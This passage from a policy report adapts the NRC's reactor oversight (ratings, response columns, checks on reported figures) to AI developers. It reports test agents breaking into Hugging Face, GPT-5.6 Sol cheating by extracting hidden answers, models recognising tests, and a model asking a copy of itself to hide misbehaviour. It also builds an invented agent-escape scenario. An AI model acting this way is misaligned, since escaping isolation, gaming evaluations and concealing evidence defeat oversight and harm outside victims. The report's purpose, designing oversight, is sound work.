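| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect the intrusion to its agents |

An inspector would first have to say what OpenAI did badly. Some of the software flaws were previously unknown, and OpenAI could argue that it can't be blamed for missing those. Its decision of 27 June is harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted that decision, reporting that the people who investigated the alert had traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network.

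The test itself may also have been a deficiency. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had given persistent agents problems that might have no solution and no safe way to give up.

How the inspector words the deficiency could decide the rating. The NRC rates a deficiency that causes several problems by their combined effect, but it does not add separate deficiencies together to make a more serious one. An inspector who wrote that OpenAI "failed to isolate its test agents" would rate the whole intrusion. One who wrote separate findings about the missed report in May, the alert in June and the unsolved tasks might rate each as less serious. OpenAI warns in its report against judging weaknesses one at a time, because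 agents can combine them into attacks that such a review would miss. An AI regulator should therefore drop the NRC's rule against adding deficiencies together when an agent combined them in a single incident.

### Two careful raters

Suppose both inspectors choose the broad wording and accept all the facts in the two reports. They could still fill in the table differently.

| Factor | Stricter rater | Milder rater |
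|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Medium: private code and data taken | Medium: the same |
| Harm possible | High: tampering could have spread to Hugging Face's many users | Medium: the agents wanted information about a test |
| Safeguards that failed | High: isolation failed, and OpenAI noticed days late | High: the same |
| Safeguards left | High: none of OpenAI's own | Medium: Hugging Face's defences |
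| Scale | High: about 700 agents | Medium: one main victim and a few others |
| Recurrence | High: back within days of a repair | Medium: the agents used a different flaw |
| **Colour** | **Red** | **White** |

Both raters have reasons for their ratings. Agents altered a private Hugging Face repository, which supports the stricter view of the possible harm, but the change never reached a release. The milder rater can also point out that Hugging Face had replaced some of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it. However, METR links the end of the attack to the end of many agents' runs, which is not a safeguard.

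Two written definitions would remove most of the gap. If only the developer's own safeguards count, the milder rater has to enter "None left", and the starting colour becomes Yellow. If scale is defined as the larger of the number of agents and the number of victims, the scale rating becomes High and the colour rises to Red. The first definition is easy to defend, because a developer should get no credit for the competence of the company its agents attacked. The second is more debatable, because seven hundred copies of one model may share a single fault, and a later incident with three agents could do far more damage.

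The raters would also need a rule for safeguards that a developer switches off on purpose. OpenAI ran the test without the protections it uses in its public products, and says those protections would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The NRC treats equipment that is out of service for planned testing as if it had its usual reliability. Under the same rule, OpenAI could count the missing protections as remaining safeguards. That would be a mistake for AI, because a model has the fewest restrictions during a test of dangerous capabilities, when the isolation around it matters most.

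The NRC's manual says staff should test a new rating procedure before issuing it, preferably on real findings. An AI regulator could do the same by giving several inspectors the same incident files and rewriting any row they often disagree on. Agreement between inspectors would not prove that a Red rating was correct, because whoever writes the definitions largely decides the result.

Even with better definitions, a finding is hard to rate when facts are missing. METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own response, so most of the evidence about which safeguards failed, and when, comes from OpenAI.

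The known scale of the incident also changed. Earlier accounts had suggested only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), so an inspector who filled in the table in July could reasonably have entered "One" for scale. But waiting for certainty can delay the rating until long after the developer has acted. If the NRC's 255-day limit had started with the alert of 19 July, the final colour would have been due on 31 March 2027, but OpenAI had stopped training and running the main model involved by 25 July 2026.

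An AI regulator should publish a provisional colour within weeks and revise it as it learns more. The NRC's preliminary label of "greater than Green" would suit the early stage, because it lets a regulator call a finding serious before it knows how serious. The evidence available by 20 July would have been enough to justify that label.

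## Whether developers' reports can be trusted

Even a provisional rating relies mostly on facts supplied by the company under review. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was the main source of evidence on its own safeguards, and quarterly indicators would put every developer in the same position. A reported figure can mislead a regulator in four ways.

| Problem | How it could arise at an AI developer | What would expose it |
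|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A faulty script drops a day of logs | A separate record of the same events |
| Favourable definition | Staff choose the meaning of "serious" that gives the lowest count | Recalculating from raw data under a fixed definition |
| Concealment | A manager leaves out an incident or delays reporting it | Logs, employees who speak up, outside victims |
| A model that behaves differently when tested | The model recognises the test and avoids misbehaving | Comparing test results with records of real use |

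A developer that reports no unauthorised actions for a quarter may have had none. It may also have lost some logs, defined "unauthorised" narrowly, hidden an incident or tested a model that had detected it was under test. Only hiding an incident requires somebody at the company to be dishonest, but these cases can all look the same from outside. The regulator therefore needs checks that don't depend on guessing the company's motives.

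### How the NRC checks reported figures

Reactor operators submit performance indicators voluntarily. But according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Program*, anything they submit must be complete and accurate in all material respects, and the agency takes enforcement action if it is not.

Until mid-2026, inspectors used inspection procedure 71151 to check samples of the figures. The last version, the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024), paired each indicator with records the plant kept for other reasons. Inspectors compared reported coolant leakage with daily operating logs, and drill participation with attendance sheets. For radiation safety, they picked ten or more of the larger doses recorded as workers left controlled areas and checked whether each was within its permit. They checked all the data behind any new indicator.

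Inspectors also looked for ways a plant could make its results look better without hiding any events. One indicator depends on how often safety equipment fails relative to how often it is used, so overestimating use lowers the reported failure rate. Plants may also leave out some safety system failures if an engineering analysis supports doing so, and inspectors checked the assumptions in those analyses.

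AI developers could lower their reported incident rates by counting more hours or fewer incidents. A developer with 20 serious incidents in 10 million agent-hours has a rate of two per million. If it also counts the time that agents spend waiting for a reply and reports 20 million hours, the rate falls to one per million. It could also decide after an internal review that five of the incidents were harmless and leave them out.

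If the NRC and an operator cannot resolve an important error, the NRC uses procedure 71150. *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026) defines an error as major if correcting it would push the indicator over a threshold and so might change the regulator's response. It defines errors as recurring if the operator repeatedly fails to resolve them within four quarters. The NRC writes to the operator, turns the indicator grey on its public website and marks it with a "D" for discrepant. It then collects the data itself or, where that isn't feasible, does extra inspections in the same area. The indicator stays grey until the NRC is satisfied that the operator can report it correctly.

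An AI regulator should copy the grey label, which warns the public not to rely on a number and doesn't require proof that anybody lied. Doing the count itself would be harder for the regulator. The NRC can work out how many shutdowns a plant had from event reports and operating logs, but an AI regulator could do the same only if the developer had kept suitable logs and the regulator already had the right to read them.

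### Settling definitions in public

Operators calculate their indicators using a guideline that the Nuclear Energy Institute produces jointly with the NRC and publishes. If an inspector and an operator interpret the guideline differently, the operator can submit a question to a working group of NRC staff and industry representatives, which normally meets in public. If the operator does not submit a question within a reasonable time, the inspector treats the disagreement as a reporting error and considers enforcement.

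Under the NRC's *Performance Indicator Program* (2012), the group discusses the question, drafts a tentative answer and normally waits until its next meeting so that others can comment. If the members still disagree, typically by the second meeting, a senior NRC official decides. The NRC then publishes the answer, which applies as part of the guideline. NEI (2001) incorporated approved answers into the guideline's text less than two years after the scheme began.

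This procedure would work well for AI, because it settles each dispute once for every company and leaves a public record. Its main weakness is that the regulated industry publishes the definitions and is one of the two parties discussing them. For AI, the regulator should control the document, and outside researchers should be able to submit questions. The procedure would also need a faster timetable, since a model could be obsolete after a few rounds of meetings.

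Public definitions can still distort behaviour. The nuclear guideline counts a large power reduction as unplanned if it begins less than 72 hours after the operator discovers the problem that requires it. An operator that waits until the fourth day therefore keeps the reduction out of the count. Waiting may be reasonable, because staff can use the time to plan the work, but it also means running longer with a known fault. The delay improves the reported figure whether or not it was justified. Comparing that figure with the plant's records would reveal no error, so an inspector would have to ask why the staff waited.

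The "time to close" indicator for AI developers has a similar flaw. If the time is measured from when the company classifies something as a safety issue, the easiest way to improve the figure is to delay the classification. Measuring from the first alert would remove most of that incentive.

### The end of the routine check

The NRC retired procedure 71151 in 2026. Its staff had argued that the procedure had produced very few violations in 25 years, that most of these involved faulty data handling, and that very few changed a plant's place in the action matrix. Inspectors also told the NRC that the procedure took more time than its importance for safety justified. The staff proposed moving the useful parts into the resident inspectors' daily work and into a procedure on how operators find and fix problems. They also proposed checking the emergency preparedness indicators every two years.

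The low number of violations is good evidence that reactor operators report accurately while inspectors are checking, but much weaker evidence that they will do so when inspectors check less. Reducing the checks probably carries little risk at reactors, where resident inspectors see much of what the figures describe and an unplanned shutdown is hard to hide. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure meant to take over some of the checks, also has to cover trend reviews, follow-up of selected problems and a team inspection every three years.

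An AI regulator would have no such record to justify light checks. In *ROP Performance Metrics* (2000), NRC staff proposed counting the reporting errors that crossed a threshold and using the first year's total as a benchmark for later years. An AI regulator could set its own benchmark by checking every figure in the first year and publishing the number of errors, then move to checking samples only if that number was low.

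Resident inspectors provide a different kind of check because they don't have to start from a reported figure. Over ten years, NRC inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure on finding and fixing problems. Twelve were White, and none of these came from the team inspection held every two years. NRC staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to notice serious deficiencies through daily inspection and follow-up of particular problems.

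### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The attempt shows how much can depend on a definition. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

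| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, though both are based on the same answers from the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

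Each rule has some justification. Counting the attempt as a failure is reasonable because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But the model might have solved the task without cheating if it had tried, in which case the lowest figure understates its ability. Leaving out the attempts avoids that guess but removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work, which is a poor measure of engineering skill but may be relevant to what the model could do in an attack.

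If a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but covered under either of the other two. A developer allowed to choose the rule after seeing the results could give the regulator the low figure without stating anything false.

The regulator should therefore set the rule before the test and require the other figures and the number of cheating attempts. A large gap between the figures would be worth investigating, because it appears only when a model cheats a lot. The regulator must also set the instructions in advance, since METR believes that the wording of the task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

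METR, the outside evaluator, did not consider any of the three figures from its test robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Tests often contain clues, such as invented companies, unusually tidy files or an obvious opportunity to misbehave. A model that detects these clues may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It could also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make it appear to need fewer safeguards.

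METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not publish how often either occurred. Apollo Research had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

A model's ability to recognise tests could distort an indicator. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model breaks its rules in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 1%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. The developer would report a fivefold improvement even though customers saw no change.

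METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. The incidents OpenAI shared included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that a company that could catch such behaviour would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. It credited OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of models extensively and for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR said it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

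That concern is sensible, but it makes the indicator hard to use. If a high rate is bad and a low rate is suspicious, no test result can reassure anybody. METR says that ordinary tests before release cannot settle the matter, and that settling it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. With that access, a regulator could compare the rate of misbehaviour in tests with the rate in similar real work. A much higher rate in real work would suggest that the test understates misbehaviour. If both rates are low, the model may still be hiding its behaviour from the monitors, but the evidence of good behaviour is stronger than the test alone could provide.

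### When concealment pays

A developer that knows of an incident gains by concealing it if the cost it avoids, G, is greater than the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the penalty, F. If an honest report would delay a launch at a cost of $50 million, and the regulator detects one concealed incident in ten, the penalty must reach $500 million ($50 million ÷ 0.1) to remove the incentive to conceal. If a developer that was caught also had to accept the original delay, a penalty of $450 million would be enough.

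| Chance of detection | Penalty needed when G is $50 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 25% | $200 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 100% | $50 million |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not outweigh a $50 million gain, even if detection were certain. The European Union's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, which reaches $500 million only if a company's turnover is about $17 billion or more.

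A developer caught hiding an incident could lose business and owe damages as well as a fine. If those losses came to $300 million in business and $150 million in damages, a fine of $50 million would be enough to deter concealment at a 10% chance of detection. These losses are difficult to predict, and some of them may also follow an honest report. A company that expects to lose customers as soon as it discloses an incident has another reason not to report it.

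The chance of detection also varies with the kind of incident. Hugging Face found the July intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its agents. When a model disables a monitoring tool inside the company, there is no outside victim to report it, so inspectors should spend more of their time on internal incidents. The risk of exposure also grows the longer a developer delays reporting. If the chance of detection is 10% each quarter, the total chance is 34% after one year and 57% after two.

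The calculation assumes that someone has found the problem and weighs the options for the company as a whole. But an engineer may fear blame, or a manager may want to keep a launch date. Fines for false reporting also won't make a developer look harder for incidents, so the regulator still needs the monitoring-coverage indicator.

### Why harsher responses can reduce reporting

Automatic escalation raises G, the developer's gain from concealment. If a report leads to a launch delay worth $50 million and the regulator doubles the delay, the developer avoids $100 million by concealing. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty for concealment would have to rise from $500 million to $1 billion to preserve the old incentive. A regulator that makes its response table stricter without improving its inspections may therefore receive fewer reports, and the decline will look like evidence that the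 stricter table worked.

Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, so the regulator learns about the hazard but not who made the mistake.

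AI regulation could not copy all of this. There are only a handful of developers, so removing a company's name would seldom hide its identity, and a company has far more money at stake than a pilot. But the regulator could treat a prompt report more leniently than an incident it discovers itself. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC's decision to leave self-identified White findings out of the action matrix has a similar aim. If prompt reporting cut the cost to an AI developer from $50 million to $10 million, the penalty needed at a 10% chance of detection would fall to $100 million.

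The protection should depend on a deadline. In the case of Services Australia, the agency that delivers Australia's welfare payments, the access took place on 18 June 2026. The developer learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Better monitoring might have alerted the developer sooner, and a legal deadline could have shortened the 10 to 40 days between the developer learning of the access and the government hearing about it.

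Under a ten-day limit like aviation's, the developer would have lost its protection unless it had learned of the access on the last day of August. The dates alone do not prove concealment, because the developer may have spent the time working out what had happened. Still, the government could have started its own checks in the meantime. A regulator should ask for a short first notice within days and accept a fuller account later. It should also use the developer's internal alerts to confirm the date of discovery, since otherwise the developer decides when the deadline begins.

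### Logs, audits and employees

Access to raw logs is probably the most useful remedy, because it helps with honest errors, favourable definitions and concealment. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of reading everything. Suppose a developer leaves 5% of serious incidents out of its reports. If inspectors check 60 randomly chosen internal alerts that should have counted as serious incidents, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If the developer leaves out only 1%, the chance falls to 45%, so a company that hides a single important incident would usually not be caught.

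Logs contain only what the developer recorded, so the regulator would have to specify which actions to log and how long to keep the records. The logging system should make any later changes to the records visible. Inspectors could do most of their review at the developer's offices to protect customers' data and trade secrets.

An audit usually examines the process that produces the figures, including who classifies incidents and whether anybody can change a classification. It is good at finding honest errors and weak controls, but is less likely to uncover an incident that managers have kept out of the system, especially if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

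Employees may know about such an incident, so protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of detection. If four people know and each has an independent 10% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 34%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 25%, the combined chance rises to 68%, and the penalty needed to deter a concealment worth $50 million to the developer falls from about $145 million to $73 million. The protection has to override confidentiality agreements and cover serious risks that break no law. Even then, a whistleblower in a team of four will find it hard to stay anonymous, and employees cannot report what a model has also hidden from them.

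### Secret tests and changing indicators

Keeping some tests secret stops developers from training their models on the questions, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record every question. The regulator would have to replace questions after use or run the model on machines that the developer cannot monitor.

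The NRC is giving up some of its control over a comparable test. Every three years, it has run simulated attacks on nuclear plants to test their guards. For the current cycle, the commissioners will let operators write the detailed scenarios, though the NRC still chooses the targets and routes of attack and reviews the result. After that, operators will run the exercises while the NRC observes and inspects. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises the change as a loss of independent inspection.

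The objection has some merit, since a company that designs its own attack has little reason to make that attack hard to stop. The problem would be limited if the NRC kept control over the targets, and its staff have until June 2028 to explain their plan for the transition. An AI regulator should keep at least that much control and choose which safeguards to attack, even if a developer's own red team carries out the attacks.

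If the regulator changed the indicators from time to time, developers would find it harder to improve a few numbers and neglect everything else. But a new indicator has no history, so nobody can tell from it whether performance is getting better or worse. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small permanent set and add two or three indicators each quarter from a longer published list. Developers would have to collect data for the whole list without knowing which figures the regulator would request.

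### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded outside evaluators work at a developer for long periods instead of testing one model before release. They could attend safety reviews, follow an incident from the first alert and compare tests with how the developer uses its models internally. METR spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, which was not enough time to do this.

An outside evaluator can have access to a model and still need the developer's permission to publish. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing. METR had accepted the same condition for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

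METR says that both it and OpenAI understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A legal scheme could fix this by requiring embedded evaluators to send their full findings to the regulator without needing the developer's approval. The developer could still ask the regulator to remove trade secrets from the public version.

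Long stays create another problem, because people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. The NRC tracks whether its resident inspectors have enough variety of experience to remain objective, and it rated itself Red on that measure for 2025. Moving evaluators between companies every few years would help, but it would be harder in AI than at reactors because there are few developers, and each would object to receiving someone who had just spent years learning a competitor's secrets.

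## Building a response table for AI developers

A regulator with inspectors inside a company and figures it can check must still decide how to respond to a bad result, and the NRC makes most of that decision in advance. Its action matrix sorts plants into five columns by their open inputs, which are the White, Yellow or Red indicators and findings that inspectors have not yet cleared.

### The NRC's five columns

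The table follows the May 2023 edition of the NRC's assessment manual. A cornerstone is "degraded" if it has one Yellow input or at least three White ones.

| Column | Trigger | What the operator does | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All inputs Green | Fixes problems through its own programme | Routine inspections only |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two Whites in a strategic area | Finds the cause and corrects it | Reviews that work in a supplemental inspection |
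| 3. Degraded performance | One degraded cornerstone, or three Whites in a strategic area | Analyses the problems separately and together | Makes a larger inspection and checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstones | One Red, several Yellows, two degraded cornerstones, or one that stays degraded for more than five quarters while a further White is open | Writes an improvement plan, gets an outside assessment of its safety culture and meets the commissioners, normally within six months | Inspects broadly, records the operator's commitments in a letter and considers orders, including a shutdown |
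| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can run the plant safely | Stops operating | Orders the shutdown and meets the company about what must change before a restart |

In 2026 the commissioners ended the rule that several White inputs together move a plant to Column 3, so a plant now usually reaches it through a Yellow input.

The columns reflect how far a problem seems to have spread. One or two Whites suggest an isolated fault, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), while Column 4 is for decline across the whole plant. More senior officials take over as results worsen. A branch chief can handle a plant in Column 2, but the regional administrator meets the managers of one in Column 3. Involving senior officials would mean less in AI, where the head of the regulator would probably already know every chief executive.

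Column 5 is the least predictable part of the table. NRC staff tried to write objective criteria for it and gave up, concluding that senior managers would have to make a subjective decision. They offer examples, such as several serious violations or a pattern of managers failing to fix earlier problems. A plant would normally pass through Column 4 first, but it doesn't have to. (Senior officials can also depart from the table in rare cases.)

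### Getting out

A plant leaves Column 2 or 3 when inspectors are satisfied that the operator has understood the problem and dealt with it. An indicator's return to Green is not enough, because old shutdowns drop out of the count after a year whether or not anyone has fixed what caused them. The NRC therefore opens a finding of the same colour alongside the indicator and keeps it open until the plant passes the inspection.

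Until 2023, findings counted for at least four quarters, however quickly the operator acted. The NRC dropped that rule to give operators a reason to prepare for inspections sooner. Column 4 is harder to leave, because a plant stays there until the NRC has verified the commitments in its letter, even if every input has closed. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC may hold extra meetings and add up to 200 hours of inspection.

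An AI regulator should copy the nuclear regulator's rule on indicators that recover by themselves and extend it to retired models. Otherwise a developer could close a finding by replacing the model, even if the new one had the same weakness.

### How many Whites make a Yellow?

When the ROP began, two Whites in a cornerstone had the same effect as one Yellow. NRC staff later found no documented technical basis for this. After studying risk models and old inspection reports, they raised the number to three.

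A rough calculation supports the choice of three White inputs. The middle of the White band, on a logarithmic scale, is an added risk of about 3.2 in a million per year. Two such inputs add 6.3 in a million, and three add 9.5, just below the Yellow threshold of 10 in a million. AI indicators have no common unit, so nobody can add a missed theft to a late safety review in this way, and any rule for combining them would be a policy choice.

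There is still a statistical case for adding them. Suppose each of the eight candidate indicators has a 5% chance of turning White in a quarter when nothing has got worse, and that these chances are independent. A sound developer would then get at least one White in 34% of quarters, but three or more in only 0.6%. One White is weak evidence, so the response to it has to be limited, but three at once are much harder to attribute to chance.

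Two things weaken this case. If each White stays open for two quarters while the regulator checks the repair, the 0.6% rises to 3.6%. The indicators also aren't really independent, because one new jailbreak could worsen several at once. A regulator that adds up Whites should therefore close them quickly and count those with a shared cause only once.

The NRC looks for patterns among minor findings. If six in a year share the same underlying weakness, it calls them a "theme" and raises it with the operator. In 2014, when the threshold was four, its staff concluded that persistent patterns of this kind did not precede a decline in performance. Such patterns have never been enough to move a plant to another column. An AI regulator should record minor findings but not use them to set a colour rating.

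### A draft for AI developers

The illustrative table below keeps five columns. It counts inputs across all five oversight areas because each area has only one or two indicators, so three Whites in a single area would be rare.

| Column | Trigger | What the developer does | What the regulator does | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine reporting | All Green | Reports every quarter and fixes its own faults | Routine inspections and tests | None needed |
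| 2. Reviewed causal analysis | One or two Whites | Explains the cause in writing within 30 days | Reviews the explanation and checks the repair | An inspector confirms the repair |
| 3. Outside inspection | Three Whites, or one Yellow | Looks for causes that the problems share | Sends a team that can follow the problem into other areas | The team confirms repairs in every area affected |
| 4. Binding commitments | One Red, two Yellows, or a Yellow and three Whites | Agrees a dated improvement plan, which its board signs | Makes the plan legally binding and may delay the next launch | Inspectors verify every commitment |
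| 5. Limits on deployment or training | The regulator concludes that the developer cannot keep a model under control, or has broken its Column 4 plan | Stops the activity named in the order | Issues the order, with a fast appeal | The regulator approves a restart |

For now, only findings could produce a Red, because the candidate indicators have no defensible Red thresholds. A column applies to the whole company, but an order in Column 5 should name particular models or activities and match what went wrong.

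| Oversight area | What an outside team would examine | Possible limit in Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Fresh attacks on the safeguards in use | Only vetted users may reach the dangerous functions |
| Model security | Simulated thefts and lists of who can copy weights | No training of more capable models until security improves |
| Model behaviour | Agents' logs and the isolation of tests | No agents acting without human approval |
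| Incident handling | Raw alerts and how staff classified them | No new launches |
| Internal governance | Safety reviews and interviews with reviewers | No new launches |

Results on model security would have to stay partly secret, which would remove some of the public pressure to improve. The NRC faced the same problem with its security cornerstone, so it notifies state governors when a plant enters Column 2 for security reasons. From Column 3 onward, it also notifies Congress and the Department of Homeland Security. An AI regulator could brief a legislative committee in the same way.

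### What takes the place of a shutdown

Operators routinely shut reactors down for refuelling and repairs while other power stations supply the electricity. Customers who have built an AI model into their software may have no substitute. An order to withdraw the model overnight might itself do harm, because a hospital or a security team could lose a tool it relied on. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring developers to keep an older model, with tested safeguards, ready to take over.

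A regulator also has milder options than withdrawing a model. It could limit the model to vetted customers, switch off the model's access to software tools, require a person to approve its actions, or cap the number of copies that run at once. These limits would be easier to defend than withdrawal, and the regulator would probably use them sooner.

Column 5 has to cover internal use as well as public products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so withdrawing a model from customers would not have stopped them. The column should arguably cover training too, although the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes a different view. In *The Frontier Scenario*, ARI's fictional account of its proposed federal law at work, officials test finished models before internal use and again before release, but they leave training alone. That avoids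 interrupting expensive runs but misses incidents that happen during training.

Neither measure protects the weights. A thief can still copy them when nobody is using the model, much as a reactor still contains radioactive fuel after it shuts down. An order to stop using a model therefore has to include a requirement to guard its weights.

The conditions for restarting may matter as much as the decision to stop. When a plant shuts down over serious performance problems, the NRC can have a special panel oversee it, with a checklist to complete before the plant runs again. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI restarted its tests the day after its repairs, and the agents were back online a day later. A restart condition would have required someone outside the test team to test the repair first.

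Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator cannot recall the copies. It could stop the developer and the large hosting sites from distributing the weights, but people who already had them could keep using them and train away the safeguards. The developer also could not count agent-hours or unauthorised actions when the model ran on other people's computers, so several of the indicators would stop working.

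The decision on a model with openly released weights has to come before the weights are published. The company's column in the response table is a poor guide to that decision, because a bad record of preventing theft hardly matters for a model the company plans to give away. Testers should instead examine what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because some users will run it that way.

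### Four quarters at an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented developer, crosses a White threshold if it misses more than 20% of simulated thefts, monitors less than 95% of agent-hours, or launches anything without a completed safety review.

In the first quarter, everything is Green. In the second, Larkfield's security staff miss three out of ten simulated thefts. On 10 July, Larkfield gives its staff a new model, and many teams start agents without telling the people who monitor the agents. Monitoring coverage falls to 91% for the quarter, and two of ten launches go ahead without a review. On 20 October, test agents escape their isolated environment and copy data from a supplier's server. The possible harm is Medium and no safeguard was left, so the decision table for findings gives Yellow.

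| Quarter | New inputs | Open inputs | Column | Column if Whites did not add up | Formal notice under the NRC's timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 1 | 1 | None needed |
| 2 | White: missed thefts | One White | 2 | 2 | By 1 September |
| 3 | White: monitoring; White: reviews | Three Whites | 3 | 2 | By 18 November |
| 4 | Yellow: escape of test agents | Three Whites, one Yellow | 4 | 3 | Early July next year |

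Larkfield missed only one theft in ten in the third quarter, but that White is still open because nobody has checked the repair. Larkfield could fairly complain, because its analysis is due 30 days after the September letter and the regulator could hardly have cleared the White by the end of that month. A faster check would not have helped either under the NRC's dating rules. An indicator counts from the first day of its quarter, so the two new Whites start on 1 July and overlap with the old one even if inspectors close it in August. An AI regulator should count Whites together only if they are still open when it assigns the column.

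In the fourth quarter, the escape and the poor monitoring may both come from teams starting agents without telling anyone. The NRC avoids counting one cause twice by removing the event from the indicator and checking whether the colour changes. If the escaped agents account for 2,000 unmonitored hours out of 4 million, coverage is still 91% without them and the colour stays the same, so both inputs count and Larkfield is in Column 4. If the monitoring White had depended on the escape, only two Whites would remain beside the Yellow, and Larkfield would be in Column 3.

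The last column of the table is the most worrying. Larkfield learns on 18 November that its third quarter put it in Column 3. By then, 131 days have passed since it handed out the new model and 29 since the escape. The outside inspection might have found the unmonitored agents, but it would have started too late to prevent the escape.

### Adding up the time

The table compares the NRC's steps, the pace of AI and the deadlines for reporting incidents. Kodama and Chen summarise the American and European deadlines as they stood in January 2026. Release dates vary a good deal between companies, so the table measures the pace of AI by the median time a model keeps first place on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. That figure shows how often the leading model changes, not how often any one developer releases a model.

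| Step or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| NRC: indicators arrive | 21 days after the quarter |
| NRC: regional office completes its review | 5 weeks after the first and third quarters, 7 after the others |
| NRC: letter to the operator | 7 or 9 weeks after the quarter |
| NRC: final colour for a finding | Up to 255 days after identifying the problem |
| NRC: inspection for Column 3 | Sometimes about a year |
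| AI: median time in first place | About 7 weeks |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California: other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code: a death | 10 days |
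| EU code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The year allowed for a Column 3 inspection is based on the NRC's experience. Its regional offices struggled to finish these inspections within four quarters, so in 2014 the agency allowed an extra quarter before a plant could move to Column 4 for staying degraded too long.

If a problem begins on the first day of a 91-day quarter, the NRC receives the figure that reflects it after 112 days, and the operator gets a letter after at least 140 days. If problems begin at random during the quarter, the average wait for a letter is at least about 95 days. The leading AI model would typically change almost twice in those 95 days, and about five times in the 255 days allowed for assigning a final colour.

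The incident deadlines are far shorter, but they apply to fewer kinds of events. California's list consists mainly of deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, plus cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Larkfield's escape injured nobody, so unless the agents used deception, California might never learn of it. The EU code would require a report within five days if the escape amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines bind developers, but none of the rules that Kodama and Chen describe sets a deadline for the regulator to respond.

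### Faster responses and what they cost

Event-triggered reports would save the most time. If Larkfield had to report within five days of its monitoring coverage falling below 95%, the regulator would know by mid-July instead of 21 October. In ARI's scenario, the developer similarly must report within four business days if it has handed much of its evaluation work to AI agents.

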